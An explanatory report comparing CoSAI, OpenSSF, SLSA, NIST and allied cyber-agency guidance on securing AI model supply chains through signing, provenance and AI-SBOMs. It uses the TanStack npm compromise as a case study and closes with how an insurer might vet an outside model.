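The attacker released 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). The malware stole credentials and spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. The attack also affected the software company Grafana Labs, whose *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) found that the intrusion was limited to the company's GitHub environment and did not reach customers' production systems.

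The TanStack packages carried valid attestations naming the correct repository, release job and build service. Several reports said these attestations met SLSA Build L3. The SLSA project disputes this, saying npm's provenance reaches only L2, which doesn't require L3's isolation between builds. The project has an interest in defending its specification, but its correction matches the published requirements. An L3 platform would have blocked this route, though the project acknowledges that SLSA's levels don't cover the misconfigured job that let the attacker in.

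A policy that accepted only packages from the expected repository and builder would not have stopped the attack, because both were genuine. But the two release runs had failed, and an alert about packages published from failed runs could have exposed the attack within minutes. SLSA also recommends independent rebuilds, which are much less practical for large models.

The TanStack case undermines one of CoSAI's arguments for signing. CoSAI says that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several parties, such as the system that builds the artifact and the one that issues signing certificates. At TanStack, the attacker only needed to control the build. Sigstore worked as designed and issued certificates to someone holding a genuine token. The token's short lifetime didn't prevent this, because the attacker used it immediately.

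Sigstore's developers recommend that training pipelines sign models in the same automated way, so hostile code in a training job could also steal the token. A company could reduce the danger by signing in a separate job that receives only the finished model's hashes. The training code would then have no token to steal, but the signing job would still sign whatever weights the training job produced.

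## How the guidance relates to OpenSSF, NIST and government guidance

CoSAI recommends the OMS specification, the model-signing library that implements it, and SLSA, all of which OpenSSF maintains. CoSAI advises companies on how to use them and proposes what they should record next. NIST and several national cyber agencies also publish advice on AI supply chains, so a company that wants to use an outside model has overlapping documents to choose from.

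### The division of labour with OpenSSF

The signing library came before CoSAI's papers. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version in April 2025. It described plans to add dataset signatures and then other metadata "as proposed under the Coalition for Secure AI". OpenSSF published OMS as a separate specification that June. The library is written in Python, but some companies want to sign and check models with software in Go, C++ or Rust. In their introduction to OMS, Maruseac and colleagues said the metadata they were discussing with CoSAI included training data sources, the model version, the hardware used and compliance attributes.

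Many of the same people work in both CoSAI and OpenSSF. Mihai Maruseac leads OpenSSF's AI/ML working group and edited both CoSAI papers while he was at Google. He has since moved to OpenAI. Eoin Wickens of HiddenLayer, a co-lead of the model-signing project, edited CoSAI's first paper and contributed to the second. Martin Sablotny of NVIDIA, another co-lead, contributed to the signing paper. Jay White of Microsoft is one of Workstream 1's three leads, and Open Source Summit (2026) listed him with Maruseac on a panel about the OpenSSF group's work.

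This overlap helps the two organisations coordinate, but a company choosing between OMS and a rival format shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

The partnership has brought in some users. IBM and Cohere, both CoSAI sponsors, adopted model signing as part of the work on the signing paper, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). In OpenSSF's podcast episode *Signing the Future* (2026), Maruseac said that Kaggle's upload software now signs models and that Kaggle's servers verify them. That would make Kaggle, which Google owns, the second large hub to use OMS, after NVIDIA's catalogue. He did not say how many models this covers.

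An OMS signature file currently holds one claim, so a company that fine-tunes a model, quantizes it and tests it on several benchmarks would need a separate file for each claim. After a long series of changes, a model could have more signature files than weight files. CoSAI's higher maturity levels would make this problem worse. The OMS developers, working with CoSAI, want to put all the claims in a single file and won't release version 2 until they have done so.

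The developers first proposed a text file with one signed statement per line. Maruseac pointed out that somebody could delete a line. For example, a hub could remove a poor test result and leave the good ones, whose signatures would still be valid. One signature over the whole list would reveal the deletion, but someone would have to sign the list again whenever an outside party added a claim, which CoSAI wants to allow. The developers had not settled on a format by July 2026.

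### How far SLSA covers models

On its website, CoSAI says Workstream 1's task is to "Extend SLSA Provenance to AI models". The first paper deferred this, and the second doesn't do it either. SLSA still has no levels for models or datasets.

A company can still use SLSA for a model, because the specification allows any kind of artifact. It can treat a training run as a build, in which the training code, datasets and any earlier model are the inputs, the computing cluster is the build platform and the weights are the output. Google (2023) promoted SLSA for machine learning before CoSAI existed. *SLSA for Models*, a proof of concept, generates provenance for models trained on GitHub's build service or Google's cloud. A company doing a large training run on its own cluster would need very different systems to generate similar provenance.

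SLSA's rules also fit models less well than programs. Provenance must name the main input to a build, but it lists other inputs only on a best-effort basis, and the build level doesn't cover those other inputs. This matters a great deal for models, because a company could fine-tune one on a platform that meets L3 and truthfully report that level even if nobody knows how the original model was trained. The SLSA project also advises tracing software back to its source code because code is "static and analyzable", but a model has no close equivalent of source code.

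OpenSSF has started to address these problems. The Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (March 2026) announced two new groups, one on model provenance and one on using graphics processors to check the integrity of very large models. The provenance group wants to extend Intel's *Atlas* (2025), a framework that records each change to a model in the system where the change takes place. The group is also studying signed summaries, in which one party confirms that it has checked the earlier steps. A customer could then accept the summary without checking every ancestor of a model, but would have to trust the signer.

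Developers even disagree about where to record a model's parent. Some want it in the SLSA provenance, as an input to the training run, while others want it in the AI-SBOM, as an ancestor of the new model. Either would work, but a customer's software has to be written to check the right place.

CoSAI's members have begun drafting maturity levels that would extend SLSA's build and source levels to machine learning. This is probably the Artifact Integrity Maturity Model that CoSAI has announced. SLSA's *Current activities* describes the project's draft on build environments, which would help detect tampering with the machines that run a build. That could also be useful for a training cluster. For now, a producer can publish SLSA provenance for a model, but there is no agreed SLSA level for models that a buyer could demand.

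### NIST's framework and its AI profile

On GitHub, CoSAI says that Workstream 1 also builds on SSDF, NIST's set of secure development practices, but neither paper mentions it. The first paper names only NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a broader guide to managing security risks. It recommends that framework, together with the international standard ISO/IEC 27001, to organisations that run AI on their own premises.

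Some of CoSAI's controls, such as code review and restricted access to source code, resemble SSDF practices, but CoSAI doesn't map its controls to SSDF. A supplier whose customer asks about SSDF has to work out which controls would satisfy the framework. SLSA is more helpful, since its developers present it as a way to measure progress towards SSDF.

The omission is odd because NIST had already extended SSDF to AI. On 26 July 2024, eight days after CoSAI's launch, it published SP 800-218A, a profile of SSDF for generative AI and other powerful general-purpose models. According to NIST's *Secure Software Development Framework* page, the profile adds practices, tasks and recommendations specific to AI model development. It recommends that producers protect training data and weights from unauthorised changes, check training data for signs of poisoning before using it, and track the data's origin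 when they know it. It also recommends that organisations acquiring a model verify its integrity, provenance and security before using it.

The profile and CoSAI's papers would work well together. NIST tells producers to supply hashes or signatures for their models but does not specify a method. CoSAI explains how to make and check a signature, and it describes attacks in more detail. NIST's advantage is its numbered list of tasks, which a customer can cite in a questionnaire and a supplier can answer point by point.

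NIST is also revising SSDF itself. It released *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025) as a draft on 17 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. By April 2026, it had not announced a final version.

Two other NIST projects cover some of the same topics. The Cyber AI Profile, which NIST released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the Cybersecurity Framework to AI. Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) adapts SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular uses of AI. COSAiS is separate from CoSAI, despite the similar name.

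### Guidance from cyber agencies and the G7

Cyber agencies from Australia, the United States and allied countries first published joint guidance on AI supply chains in October 2025. The US National Security Agency (NSA) released it in March 2026. The guidance is for organisations that develop, buy or deploy AI. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* says buyers should use it to decide what to ask and require of vendors.

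The agencies divide the supply chain into training data, models, software, infrastructure, hardware and third-party services. CoSAI divides it into only four parts and includes hardware in infrastructure. This difference could matter because a company that works through CoSAI's tables will find little about where its chips came from.

The agencies also pay more attention than CoSAI to who the suppliers are. NCSC New Zealand's edition, *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, tells organisations to identify suppliers, manufacturers, distributors, retailers and subcontractors, and to seek information on security controls. It warns that whoever owns or controls a system can influence its performance or bias, and that ownership may change. CoSAI concentrates on whether somebody has tampered with an artifact. If another company bought a model's producer,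 the signature on the existing files would still be valid, but an organisation using the model might no longer want to trust that signer's next release.

Governments have also promoted AI-SBOMs. The US cyber agency CISA said in 2023 that software bills of materials should include AI models and the data they depend on. The cyber agencies of the G7 countries supported the idea in a vision statement in 2025 and in guidelines in 2026, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026). CoSAI also recommends AI-SBOMs but doesn't specify which fields they should contain.

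Researchers at Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre argue in *AI Supply Chain* that a bill of materials can help an organisation decide what to buy and, after an incident, quickly find out which vulnerabilities it has inherited from suppliers. It might also help investigators work out who was behind an attack. Their report *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes AI supply chains as globally distributed and increasingly opaque. That opacity is a reason to want AI-SBOMs, but they will probably have gaps, because a supplier can't list a component that its own supplier never disclosed.

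Maruseac hopes companies will eventually generate AI-SBOMs automatically from signed provenance records, so that nobody has to reconstruct a training run from spreadsheets. That depends on producers signing records at every stage, which few do now.

### CoSAI's criticism of other frameworks

In its first paper, CoSAI justifies its work partly by the shortcomings of three earlier frameworks: Google's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), Microsoft's AI Security Bug Bar, and ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems from the research organisation MITRE. CoSAI says they typically concentrate on deployed models and pay too little attention to provenance, cryptographic checks and pre-trained models from untrusted sources. The comparison of strengths and weaknesses promised in the paper's summary consists of one sentence on each framework and a general verdict on all three.

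The verdict is too harsh on MITRE's ATLAS, which lists AI supply chain compromise as an attack technique and divides it into types that include hardware, software, data and models. Its countermeasures include code signing and verifying AI artifacts. CoSAI's signing paper still adds something, because ATLAS doesn't explain how to build a signing system.

Although SAIF may leave gaps, Google's separate paper *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain* describes the risks and explains how the company uses provenance to control them. The CoSAI paper's editors from Google presumably knew of this work. CoSAI has since taken over part of the work it criticised. OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025) lists Google's donation of SAIF among the coalition's initiatives.

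CoSAI has a stronger case when it complains that AI security guidance is fragmented, although its own papers have added to the fragmentation. In April 2026, CoSAI, NIST, OWASP and four other organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their advice, as the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026) reported. OpenSSF's AI/ML group also began meeting every two weeks with others, including CoSAI and the developers of the SPDX format for AI-SBOMs.

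### Accepting a model from outside

The differences are easiest to see in a single task. Suppose an insurance company wants to use a model that somebody else trained. This is what each source would have it do:

| Guidance | What to ask for | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI | Provenance and a signed model; for a hosted model, also proof of the provider's security | A valid signature from an approved signer; scan reports, access logs, outside audits |
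| OpenSSF | An OMS signature and, where available, SLSA provenance | Files that match the signed manifest; provenance that matches what the buyer expected |
| NIST's SP 800-218A | The integrity, provenance and security of the model and its components | Hashes or signatures, plus scans and tests before use |
| Allied cyber agencies | The identity of everyone in the supply chain, and their security controls | Information from the suppliers |
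| CISA and G7 work on AI-SBOMs | A list of the models, data and software in the product | The list itself |

If the insurer rents a hosted model, it can question the supplier. CoSAI suggests requesting cryptographic proof that the provider's machines match their declared configuration, vulnerability scans of the infrastructure, evidence of access controls and monitoring, the model's provenance, and independent security assessments. A large customer might get most of this, but a small one will probably receive an audit report and a standard contract. CoSAI doesn't say which items a small customer should insist on.

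If the insurer downloads a free model from a hub, there may be nobody to answer its questions, so the agencies' advice to seek information from suppliers is harder to follow and the technical checks become more important. Without the producer's help, the insurer can verify the signature if there is one, refuse file formats that can run code, and test the model in a sandbox. However, it can't create a missing signature or provenance record.

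CoSAI recommends a policy against deploying models with missing provenance. Applied strictly, this policy could exclude a large share of the models people download, including the quantized copies that Liu and Tsai examined. None of these documents sets a minimum for how complete a provenance record must be, so the insurer would have to decide. It might reasonably accept a gap for a model that sorts incoming mail, but not for one that approves claims.

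None of the guidance is legally binding on the insurer, but the insurer can make parts of it binding on a supplier by writing them into a contract. The SLSA project suggests that customers do this or require certification by an outside auditor. For a vendor's model, the contract could require an OMS signature, an AI-SBOM and notice of any change of ownership. A free download usually comes under a licence with no security commitments, so the insurer can only enforce its own rules about what it will run.
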